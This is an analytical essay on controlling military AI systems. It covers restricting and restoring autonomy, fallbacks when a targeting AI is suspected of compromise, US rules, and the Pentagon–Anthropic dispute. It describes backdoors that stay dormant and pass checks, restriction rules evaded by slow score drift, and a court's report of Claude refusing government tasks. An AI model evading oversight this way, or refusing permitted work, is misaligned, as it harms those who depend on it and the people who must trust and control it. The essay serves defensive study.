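Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, examined this problem in an August 2026 Modern War Institute article on which actions an autonomous weapon's software may take without asking a person again. His example is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target. The munition loses its data link and satellite navigation and correctly gives up its permission to attack. Then it receives one clean position signal. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, the munition regains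 permission immediately, even though the enemy may have paused its jamming to make that happen.

Oktenli's rule is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". Without it, a system whose evidence hovers around a threshold can switch back and forth between modes, which Oktenli calls permission flapping. Thermostats avoid the same problem by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. The right delay depends on the weapon. A short-range defence against a mass attack may need its permissions back in seconds, while a munition flying near civilians can wait. Oktenli therefore recommends a process instead of a single number:

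1. Define what evidence each kind of action requires, such as working sensors, a confirmed target and a recent position.
2. Remove a permission as soon as a required condition fails, and return it only after good evidence has lasted for some time.
3. Tie the returned permission to the evidence that justified it, so that it lapses if the target track, the model version or the rules change.
4. Have testers attack the recovery rule itself, for example with pulses of jamming, to see whether permissions return too early.

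This was written for jamming, but most of it also applies to AI advice. The targeting cell could require several days of clean checks before it leaves a restricted mode, and restart the count after every model update. By contrast, Sahoo's ladder uses the same scores to restrict a system and to restore it, so in the river example the drones regain some freedom after only five minutes.

One version of the rule showed a weakness in a simulation. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated agent one of six levels of authority based on a score for trust, stability and risk. Their policy cut the agent's authority at once if the score fell by more than 0.10 in a single interval, and raised it by one level only after three good intervals in a row. They compared this with a symmetric policy that needed three intervals to either lower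 or raise authority. The table shows for how many of 20 intervals the agent kept more authority than its score justified.

| How the fault developed | Cut at once, restore slowly | Symmetric policy |
|---|---|---|
| Suddenly | 0.8 intervals | 9.8 intervals |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 |

The restriction reacted only to sudden drops in the score, so when the score fell gradually, the agent usually kept its authority however low the score went. A navigation spoofer exploits the same weakness by letting a false position drift slowly. Oktenli's version would avoid this weakness if the required conditions were fixed minimum levels. Shihab and colleagues suggest adding such a trigger but have not tested one. Their simulation used random numbers as scores and involved no real agent, so it shows how the rules behave but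 not how often AI systems fail gradually.

Oktenli also considers the objection that if weapons lose permissions whenever their evidence gets worse, an enemy can jam continuously to create a sanctuary where the weapons will not attack. Oktenli replies that the enemy is jamming anyway, and that leaving a weapon's permissions unchanged does not defeat the jamming but "simply converts uncertainty into permission". Designers should instead decide in advance what a weapon can still do. It may keep navigating, watch a target, relay data or return to a set area, and may even attack some kinds of target if several of its own sensors agree.

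The reply makes the sanctuary smaller but does not remove it, because an enemy unit under heavy jamming would still be safer from these weapons. Whether to accept that depends again on *F* and *M*. A force can find a jammer by its signal, but a false report that makes a staff distrust its AI does not reveal the enemy's position. The sanctuary problem may therefore be worse for decision-support systems, and a force that relies on them needs a fallback good enough to make such false reports hardly worth the enemy's effort.

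### Clearing a system whose fault was never found

When investigators know what went wrong, they can say what must happen before the system returns to service. *SCOPE-DT* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, records the cause of each incident, the repair it requires, and the evidence that would prove the repair. The agent regains its normal authority only when that evidence is authentic, recent and relevant, and the requirement reopens if the evidence later proves invalid.

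The cause also determines how quickly a system can return to service. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers far larger disasters, but its distinction between accidents and hostile systems applies here. Automatic circuit breakers with a quick reset suit accidents, because the problem stops once the connection that caused it is broken. If the system is hostile, relaxing the restrictions before removing the threat recreates the situation that led to them. Until someone finds the fault, staff do not know which case they are in.

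They may then be tempted to rely on the system's later good behaviour. A compromised system passes the check described earlier 10 percent of the time, and a sound one passes it 95 percent of the time. After two alarms, the probability of compromise is 77 percent. One clean result lowers it to 26 percent, two to 3.5 percent, and three to 0.4 percent, which is less than before the first alarm. Three clean days would therefore seem to be enough to restore the system.

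This assumes that the fault is still active and that the check would still detect it. Suppose the alarms came from a backdoor that reacts to a marker painted on enemy vehicles, and the enemy has since washed the marker off. The model now behaves exactly like a sound one, so a clean result is no evidence that the backdoor is gone. If the staff think that half of all compromises could become undetectable in this way, the probability that the system is compromised never falls below 62 percent, however many checks it passes. At that probability, fully restoring the system makes sense only if doing without it would cause over 1.6 times as much harm as relying on a compromised one (0.62/0.38).

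An innocent explanation for the alarms is much better evidence that a system can be trusted than good behaviour is. Investigators might discover that both checks used the same outdated map, or that an enemy had forged the documents behind the disagreement. They can rerun a saved copy of the suspect model and give the same inputs to a model from another developer. If both make the same mistake, the data are the likely cause. If only the suspect model makes it, there is more reason to suspect that model. This test works only if the staff saved the exact model, settings and inputs when the alarm sounded, which is a good reason to copy everything before anyone restarts or updates the system.

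Replacing a suspect model may be easier than showing that it is not compromised. Restoring an earlier version helps only if a later update introduced the fault. A model from another developer is unlikely to contain the same planted fault, but it needs its own tests. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that evidence about one configuration may not hold after a material change. A repaired model also needs new tests, because the repair may have left a backdoor in place.

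If no replacement is available, the suspect system can still do work that staff can check completely. It might search for documents that analysts read, or flag possible vehicles for a drone operator to confirm by eye. A commander who needs more during an offensive can restore more functions for a fixed period, as long as the permission ends automatically and the staff record that the fault is still unexplained.

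## Carrying on with human staff

Once a commander disconnects a suspect AI system, people have to do its work. The fictional targeting cell's 20 people would work out 30 targets a day by hand, down from 300 with the AI. They could manage even 30 only if they were still in their posts, remembered how to do the work and could reach data that the AI had not shaped.

### What a working fallback needs

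In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) argues that a fallback which is "documented but not resourced is not a control". Shelby writes about British financial firms, which often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. People provide that protection only if there are enough of them, they can still work without the AI, and they practise doing so. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm replaces its rule-based software for monitoring payments with an AI model and then scraps the old software. The firm then has nothing to go back to, even if its plans still list a fallback. In another, a firm adds an AI assistant for customer queries but keeps its call centre, which works as a fallback until the firm cuts it to save money.

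Shelby offers an argument and invented examples rather than data, but the argument applies to any staff that AI makes more productive. Suppose the targeting cell shrinks from 20 people to 10, and each reviewer spends 24 minutes on a proposal instead of 48. The cell still produces 300 targets a day with the AI, so the cut seems to have no downside, but without the AI it can now produce only 15 a day, half as many as before.

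| What the fallback needs | In the targeting cell | How the cell could lose it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| People | Enough trained staff to work in shifts | Commanders cut posts because the AI saves time |
| Practised skill | Analysts who can get from a raw picture to a finished target | Analysts only review what the AI proposes |
| Readable data | Pictures, reports and dated records that staff can search themselves | AI summaries replace the originals |
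| Separate communications | A way to send requests and orders outside the AI platform | The map, the messages and the approval form move into one program |
| A smaller plan | A list of what the corps will stop doing | Units still expect 300 targets a day |

The data may be the hardest part to arrange. Delaporte (2026) points out in *Balancing Performance and Cognitive Dependence* that AI models are largely interchangeable, and that military users depend more on the platform that connects them to sensors and databases. If only the model is suspect, staff can keep the platform and work from its maps and pictures. If they distrust the platform too, they lose its data as well as the model's advice, so they need copies of the target and no-strike lists stored elsewhere. Each entry should show when someone last verified it, because an old copy can contain the kind of mistake that led to the strike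 at Minab.

A fallback may also have to last for months. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 and planned to remove its models by the end of August. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a "fast-tracked" migration that was still under way. The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. According to the Korean site iNews24, which relayed the story, the removal ran late because Claude was part of so many systems. The Pentagon could keep using Claude while it brought in other models, but a force that had to disconnect a compromised model at once would have to rely on its fallback until replacements were ready.

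Nobody can work 12 hours a day for months without a break. If everyone in the cell has two days off in seven, the cell's labour falls from 240 hours a day to about 171, enough for 21 targets.

### Where the figure of 2,000 people comes from

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven, is the source of the claim that the corps used Maven to match the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell with roughly 20 people. The older cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members", so the comparison makes any human fallback look hopeless. However, the study does not footnote the comparison or define performance. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, whom the study does not identify, and watched one exercise.

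In May 2026, Kahn and colleagues made a stronger version of this claim. Citing Probasco, they wrote that the 2003 cell "required over two thousand support staff to function effectively". They also credited Maven with cutting the time for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but Probasco's passage compares numbers of people, not times.

Records from 2003 suggest that the two numbers measure different things, and that the figure of 2,000 is probably the staff of the whole air operations centre. *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003), the U.S. Air Force's statistical summary of the air campaign, lists 1,966 people in the centre on 21 March 2003. The centre ran the whole air war, which involved more than 41,000 flights in 30 days. *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force report from the centre by Orban, describes the targeting cell as a "25-person team".

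Comparing 20 people with 25 would be unfair in the other direction, because it leaves out others who contributed on both sides. The cell of 2003 relied on the rest of the centre and worked with its planners before any attack went ahead. The corps also had outside support, including at least 21 companies that helped develop Maven.

The Air Force's figures give a rough check on the fictional cell. In 30 days, the centre flew 156 missions against time-sensitive targets, such as Iraqi leaders, and 686 against other mobile or important targets, or about 28 a day in total. If the 25-person cell handled all of them, 20 people could have handled about 22 a day. If it handled only the 156 time-sensitive missions, they could have handled about 4 a day. A rate of 30 a day is therefore optimistic, but closer to the upper estimate than the hundredfold saving would suggest.

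The 2003 cell also used computers. Orban describes an officer calling up satellite photographs, maps and lists of available aircraft and weapons with a few clicks. A realistic fallback for Maven is therefore probably older software rather than paper, which is another reason to keep one of the systems Maven replaced.

Adding people would help, but the cell would need 200 people to work out 300 targets a day by hand. The air operations centre nearly tripled its staff of 672 for the 2003 war, but only about 43 percent of the wartime staff had formal training in its work. Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War* describes an American task force in Iraq that brought in many more analysts to comb through its intelligence, and calls this "an unsustainable solution in the long run".

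### Choosing 30 targets out of 300

The average of 8 hours per target hides large differences. Suppose the AI's 300 daily proposals fall into four groups, with these invented figures:

| Kind of target | Proposals a day | Hours each by hand | If it waits a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery and launchers firing on the corps | 20 | 4 | Soldiers may die |
| Headquarters and units on the move | 40 | 8 | The target may disappear |
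| Fixed military sites in open country | 160 | 5 | Usually little changes |
| Buildings in or near towns | 80 | 15 | Usually little changes |

Checking all 300 targets would take 2,400 hours, and the cell has 240. To finish as many as possible, it would check the 20 weapons that are firing (80 hours) and 32 fixed sites (160 hours). That makes 52 targets, but every headquarters and unit on the move might get away. A better rule is to choose targets by what would happen if they waited. The cell would then still check all 20 weapons, but it would spend the other 160 hours on half of the moving targets. It would finish 40 targets and drop 260, including every building in a town. Those buildings take the most checking, and a mistake there is the most likely to kill civilians.

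Without the AI, though, the cell would have to find its own targets instead of choosing from a list of 300, so its main decision would be where to look. It might assign most analysts to reports from troops under fire and from radars that track incoming shells, and few or none to searching satellite pictures for new sites.

The first day would be harder because the AI's earlier proposals would be in doubt. If 100 approved strikes were still waiting, rechecking them at 48 minutes each would take 80 hours, a third of the day's labour. A prepared plan should start by postponing all strikes on fixed sites and buildings, which would take almost no time.

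The commander also has to shrink the operation to what human staff can handle. An attack that depends on hitting 300 targets a day cannot go ahead unchanged with only 40, and the units involved need to know that before they move. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* describes a similar arrangement on one American warship, called the "Get-Home Box", which bypassed the ship's advanced electronics and let the crew steer with basic electrical signals and auxiliary engines. The box let the ship return to port but did not restore its other functions.

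### How Ukrainian operators restored power in 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), they struck all three within 30 minutes. They had probably stolen passwords beforehand, and they opened circuit breakers remotely through the companies' own systems. They then hindered repairs by wiping computers, disabling devices that connected substations to the network and scheduling backup power supplies to shut down. The US government later attributed the attack to Russia. CISA's account relies on interviews with the companies' staff because the American team could not examine the technical evidence.

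SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) describes how attackers also tied up one company's phone lines with thousands of fake calls, so customers could not report that their power was out. A staff that switches from its AI platform to the telephone could find its lines blocked in the same way.

The operators switched to manual control and had the power back in about six hours. Lee and Conway, in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack*, attribute this largely to operators who "still knew how to run things manually". Both helped investigate the attack and write the 2016 analysis, and Lee now runs a company that sells security for such systems. They also stress the less famous fact that the companies went without their automation for almost a year.

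The case resembles a compromised AI system more closely than jamming does, because the attackers used the control system's normal functions. CISA advises companies to run exercises that assume the control system is actively working against safe operation. SANS and E-ISAC recommend rehearsing how to cut off remote access, keeping known-good copies of important files in a vault, and being ready to stop every change that could do harm. For the targeting cell, that last step means postponing pending strikes.

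The blackout was still an easier problem than bad advice from an AI system, because it was obvious that something was wrong and an engineer at the substation could check whether a breaker was open or closed. The operators had also dealt with lightning strikes and broken equipment for years, which gave them regular practice at working without automation. People who use an AI system that rarely fails don't get that practice, so a military force has to arrange it.

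### How skills fade

Navigating without satellites is the closest military example of a skill that people lost because a machine was better at it. The Dakota Digital Academy essay, by a former US Navy officer, argues that easy access to satellite positions makes navigators less skilled and therefore more dependent on satellites. It cites the official report on the loss of the minesweeper USS Guardian, which ran aground while its crew relied too heavily on satellite positions and digital charts and did not check by eye. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars, but reversed that decision 15 years later. The Army still requires trainee officers to find their way without satellites.

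Delaporte draws the same parallel and wants forces to train both with AI and without it. The inference is reasonable, but a shipwreck and a change of curriculum don't show how fast an intelligence analyst's skills fade. Navigation may be easier to keep up, because navigators can check their own estimate of their position against the satellite reading and see at once how far off they were. Analysts may wait weeks to learn whether a target was what they thought, and sometimes they never find out.

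A force could measure how much manual skill its own staff lose. Analysts would work out a set of old targets by hand before they start using the AI, then a similar set every six months. If the average time per target rises from 8 hours to 12, the number of targets the cell can work out by hand drops from 30 a day to 20. Turnover also reduces this skill. If a third of the cell moves on each year and newcomers learn only the AI system, after three years nobody is left who has done the work by hand.

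Blind checks on the AI's advice can also give analysts practice. With five checks a day, each of the 20 analysts does one every four days. The cell processes 45 fewer targets as a result, the same reduction as with extra review.

### The 101st Airborne's exercise in April 2026

DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026) describes a simulated battle at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in which Col. Ryan Bell's brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division used a great deal of new technology. One company broke through a fortified position with 35 drones and about 100 pounds of explosive. Two ground robots carried charges to clear the mines and wire. Engineers would otherwise have to crawl forward under fire to do this.

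The brigade's staff had also spent a year building their own AI tools, which they used to analyse missions, look for weaknesses in plans and turn orders from higher headquarters into their own in under half an hour. Bell kept AI out of two tasks. Bell wrote the commander's intent personally, and the staff came up with the possible courses of action themselves, because Bell thinks language models understand three-dimensional space poorly. Whether or not Bell is right about that, the staff kept practising the most important part of planning.

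They did less to preserve their ability to read intelligence without help. One tool processed about 25,000 battlefield reports. At two minutes per report, reading them all would take 833 hours, or three and a half 12-hour days for 20 people. Without the tool, the staff would have to decide which reports to leave unread.

Bell said that soldiers "still have to be able to fight without" the technology. The principle is sound, but the exercise is weak evidence that the brigade could do so, because DefenseScoop describes no period in which the staff had to work without their AI. The published accounts of this exercise and of the jamming at the National Training Center also don't describe a unit whose AI had been secretly altered.

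### An exercise with a secretly altered AI

Such an exercise would not need a brigade in the desert or a model with a real backdoor. A targeting staff could do it at their desks in a few days, with umpires altering the AI's output before it reaches the screen. It might run like this:

1. Before each run, the umpires draw lots to decide whether the AI will be sound or altered. Neither the staff nor their instructors know the result.
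2. In altered runs, the umpires make one kind of change, such as leaving out a type of launcher or marking an old record as recently verified.
3. In some sound runs, the umpires plant false evidence of tampering, as an enemy might.
4. The staff work normally and may restrict or disconnect the AI whenever they choose.
5. If they have not done so by a set hour, the umpires disconnect it, so that every run also tests the fallback.
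6. Afterwards the umpires reveal what they changed and what would have exposed it.

Staff who know the purpose of the exercise will be unusually suspicious. A force could instead tell everyone that any exercise during the year may include an altered AI, and then alter the AI in only a few of them.

| Measure | How to record it | What would distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Hours from the first altered output until the staff report a problem with the AI | Leaving out runs in which they never noticed |
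| Bad advice accepted | Share of altered proposals that the staff approve | Ignoring targets that the AI omitted |
| Time to switch | Hours from disconnection to the first target finished without the AI | Letting the staff prepare beforehand |
| Output afterwards | Valid targets on the first and third days | Counting targets without checking them |
| Sound systems abandoned | Share of unaltered runs in which the staff disconnect the AI | Holding too few unaltered runs |

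For the second measure, umpires could have reviewers record an answer before and after seeing the AI's advice, as Kahn and colleagues did at West Point. Comparing the two answers shows how often the advice led reviewers to abandon a correct judgement. Only some reviewers should do this, since answering first may make people more careful.

The last measure can change which staff looks better. Suppose two staffs each do 12 runs with altered systems and 12 with sound ones. Staff A detects nine of the altered systems but abandons six sound ones. Staff B detects only six but abandons none. If 1 percent of real systems are compromised, and relying on a compromised system for a day does nine times the harm of needlessly disconnecting a sound one, Staff A's decisions would do more than ten times as much harm as Staff B's. Staff A would do better only if more than 18 percent of systems were compromised.

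A few runs would show little about how reliably a staff detects the change. If it detects the change in all 10 altered runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 30 altered runs without a miss, the upper limit is just under 10 percent. This is a strong reason to use small staff exercises that a force can repeat, and to reserve large exercises for testing whether units in the field can operate with fewer targets.

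### The cost of slowing down

A force that gives up its AI may lose to an enemy that keeps its own. Delaporte notes that American doctrine aims for "decision advantage", meaning analysing and deciding faster than the enemy. Attackers are also getting faster. According to Lee and Conway, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid took 20 people 45 minutes, and a year later the same group had malware that could do the work in 45 seconds.

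The former Navy officer argues that American forces have valued speed too highly since the 1970s and 1980s, at the expense of systems that people can still run after an attack. The officer accepts, though, that missile defence has to be automated. On the officer's ship, a crew member could turn a key to stop the Aegis system from firing. Turning the key would end an unwanted attack but would not shoot down an incoming missile. People are too slow to take over when seconds matter, so the fallback has to be a second automatic system with a different design.

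Most targeting allows more time than that, and people can be quick when they have few targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aerospace World Special* reports that in 2003 aircraft sometimes struck new targets within five minutes of detection. An officer in the targeting cell told Orban that the cell had got help to special forces in two to three minutes. These were the best cases, described by people with reason to be proud of them. They suggest that losing AI mainly reduces the number of targets a staff can handle, and that the staff may still deal quickly with the few that can't wait.

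The objection is stronger against practising in wartime. In a full day without the AI, the cell handles 270 fewer targets. If that day of practice raises its output without the AI from 20 targets a day to 30, the cell would have to work without the AI for 27 days to make up the loss. Full rehearsals therefore belong in peacetime or quiet periods, while daily blind checks can maintain the skill during a war.

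A fallback also makes it easier to disconnect a compromised system. Gruetzemacher, writing about emergency shutdowns of power and computer networks, argues that leaders are more likely to order one if they know the damage will be manageable. The same reasoning applies to the corps during an offensive. On the scale used for the restriction threshold, suppose that relying on a compromised AI for a day causes a harm of 15. Suppose also that disconnecting it causes a harm of 12 with no fallback, because nobody is dealing with the guns firing on the corps, and 6 with a fallback that covers those guns. The commander should then disconnect the AI once the probability of compromise passes 40 percent (6/15) with the fallback, or 80 percent (12/15) without it. Two independent alarms raise the probability to about 77 percent, which is still below the 80 percent threshold, so a commander with no fallback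 would be right to keep using a system that is probably compromised.

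## Rules, suppliers and the authority to switch off

A good fallback makes it practical to disconnect a suspect AI system, but somebody still needs the authority to order it. American rules are fairly clear about who has that authority for weapons, but they barely address decision-support systems. The companies that build the models also have some power over them, and the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court in 2026 in a dispute over that power.

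### What American rules require

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build weapons that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot, but it does require a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon can't, it must break off or get further input from its operator. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions off. The directive's definition of failure covers some kinds of subversion, listing "infiltration into the industrial supply chain" alongside jamming, spoofing and decoys.

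An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exception applies. The deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need.

The directive covers only weapons. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that this leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They consider this a serious gap, because such software shapes a decision before any person takes part in it. The directive's wording supports them and also makes the boundary look arbitrary. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that point out possible targets to an operator and prioritise them, but the directive doesn't cover the same functions when they run on a staff officer's computer instead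 of as part of a weapon.

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), sets separate rules for testing and is not limited to weapons. Testers must try data poisoning and evasion, in which an attacker manipulates the AI into giving wrong results. They use simulation to explore how a system fails and how well it works in a degraded state. They also assess whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour, and they support ways to disengage a system in service or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. A force would need all of this to deal with a compromised system. But the manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, including language models. The Pentagon intends to add them when the test procedures mature.

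| System | Directive 3000.09 | Manual 5000.101 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon with a conventional vision model | Applies | Applies |
| Conventional vision model that proposes targets to a staff | Does not apply | Applies |
| Language model that summarises reports or ranks targets | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Congress has started to fill the gap. Section 1533 of the 2026 defence authorisation act provides for a team drawn from across the Pentagon to assess AI models, and the team will develop a standard framework for doing so, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways. Section 1535 sets up a steering committee on more advanced AI. The framework could eventually set the tests a language model must pass before it is bought, but it would not by itself establish who may disconnect a model that a targeting staff is using.

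Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision support. They propose naming one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement, requiring careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, and keeping readable logs of the model's reasoning. Naming a person is easy and useful. The review requirement is likely to fail unless something also limits the number of targets. The commander in the fictional corps has 2.4 minutes for each of 300 proposals, and without more time, commanders will mostly sign off on targets without reviewing them carefully. None of the proposals gives anyone the authority to restrict the system, which the person accountable for its results would surely want.

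### Speed and assurance

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, issued an AI strategy that puts speed first. The strategy and NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, both set a target of deploying new models within 30 days.

The military has good reason to adopt AI quickly. Its enemies are adopting AI too, and a force that waits for certainty will fight with older tools. Older models aren't necessarily safer, either. When Anthropic recreated part of its worst hacking incident, its newer models behaved better than the older one. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), by Paul Scharre, supports the strategy's emphasis on speed and attributes slow adoption to bureaucracy, purchasing rules and military culture, not ethics policies. If that is right, dropping safeguards would save the Pentagon little time.

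Scharre adds that assurance, the work of showing that a system can be trusted, will have to catch up. Because of poor assurance, the US military lost the use of the Patriot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. After a Patriot shot down a second friendly aircraft, the military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion.

Thirty days is not long for testing. If the whole targeting cell did nothing else, it could work out 900 test cases by hand in that time. Those cases would give it a 95 percent chance of catching a fault that affects one input in 300, or about one target a day at the cell's normal rate. Rarer faults would probably get through. A central test organisation could do much better by reusing a large stock of solved cases, if it had the staff and the money.

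Critics doubt that it has either. Directive 3000.09 lists the officials who must approve, test and monitor an autonomous weapon. There is no such list for a language model used for decision support, so no one is clearly responsible for its assurance. Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask the Pentagon to pay for more testing while models are already in use but the new framework is not ready. They give no figure for current spending, so the size of the shortfall is unknown. The gap in responsibility is easier to establish because it follows from what the two rules exclude.

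### Britain, NATO and China

Other governments have written broader principles. NATO's 2021 AI strategy covers AI in defence generally. Its principle of governability calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon's principles, adopted in 2020 and reprinted in Directive 3000.09, use almost the same words. So American policy calls for an off switch on all military AI, but sets detailed requirements only for weapons.

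Britain has gone further towards saying who is responsible. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies across defence and has organisations appoint a senior officer to answer for the responsible use of AI.

In a paper for a United Nations arms conference in December 2021, China called on states to keep weapon systems under human control and ensure that people can suspend them at any time. This is stronger than "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it is a diplomatic appeal about weapons and does not specify what a Chinese staff officer is allowed to do about an AI adviser suspected of being compromised.

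### The limits that Anthropic kept

The Anthropic dispute began over contract terms in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil and asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Hegseth's January strategy then required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

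On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk. The court noted that the two threats contradicted each other, because they treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

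Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

### Who can change a model in use

The first of those warnings failed in court. According to undisputed evidence before the California court, once Anthropic hands over a finished model, it cannot access, alter or shut down that model, or see what military users ask it. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and updating it means replacing it with a newly trained one. The two usage limits existed only in the contract, and there was no technical means of enforcing them. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

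If a model runs on the supplier's own servers, the supplier can cut off access to it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes how Anthropic disabled access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, after the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. An allied staff that used either model through Anthropic's servers would have lost it at once because of a friendly government's order.

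| What a supplier can do | Model on the force's own network | Model on the supplier's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model during an operation | No, on the evidence about Claude | Yes |
| Switch it off | No, on the evidence about Claude | Yes |
| Train new limits or faults into the next version | Yes | Yes |
| Refuse to supply the next version | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows are the stronger part of the government's case. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas of the federal appeals court in Washington suggested that it made little difference whether the court considered the model in use or a later one, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A static copy protects a force from its supplier only until the next update, which is always soon under a 30-day target.

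Testing before each update provides some protection. The Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluated every new Claude model before approving it, although Manual 5000.101 did not require them to. The California court noted that the government's record contained no explanation of why such tests would miss hidden biases. A good reason is that a backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears, but this applies equally to every supplier, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

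Keeping the supplier out also has a drawback, because Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude and so cannot notice if the model starts to behave strangely there. The government version includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. The monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores, so they go unread unless someone in the Pentagon checks them.

### Two courts, two answers

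The Pentagon had used two laws at once, which led to two cases.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who can be a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon |

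In California, Judge Rita Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. Officials had kept negotiating after the declaration, and one wrote "I think we are very close here" the next day. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026) report that Lin vacated the declaration. The government replied that the ruling did not affect its separate action under section 4713, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The law firm A&O Shearman explains that section 4713 is also broader, because it covers information technology in general and lets the Pentagon tell contractors to exclude a company from their subcontracts.

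Three weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld that action by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that those restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute during an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. At least one of the refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial model, not the version for national security users.

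The judges disagreed most over whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The law refers to a person who may "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's view that what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA, an industry association that supported Anthropic in court, fears that any supplier who enforces an open contract term could now count as a risk.

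On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

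### Open limits and hidden faults

However the law defines "manipulate", a commander should distinguish a model's published limits from hidden ones. Staff can find out before a battle that a model refuses a certain task by asking it to do the task, and can then plan to do that work another way. A refusal during an operation is a harmful but visible loss of service. A secret loyalty or a backdoor is neither published nor visible, and a ruling that puts it in the same legal category as a published limit doesn't help anyone find it.

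Open limits can cause trouble if nobody is sure what they cover. Michael stated that Anthropic had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which the Pentagon took as a challenge. The company's chief executive later confirmed that it had no objection, and the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier who reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for the force. Thayer is right that a staff should not have to settle such a question in the middle of a war. The remedy is a contract that settles it beforehand, or another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals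 court that the government could decline to buy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

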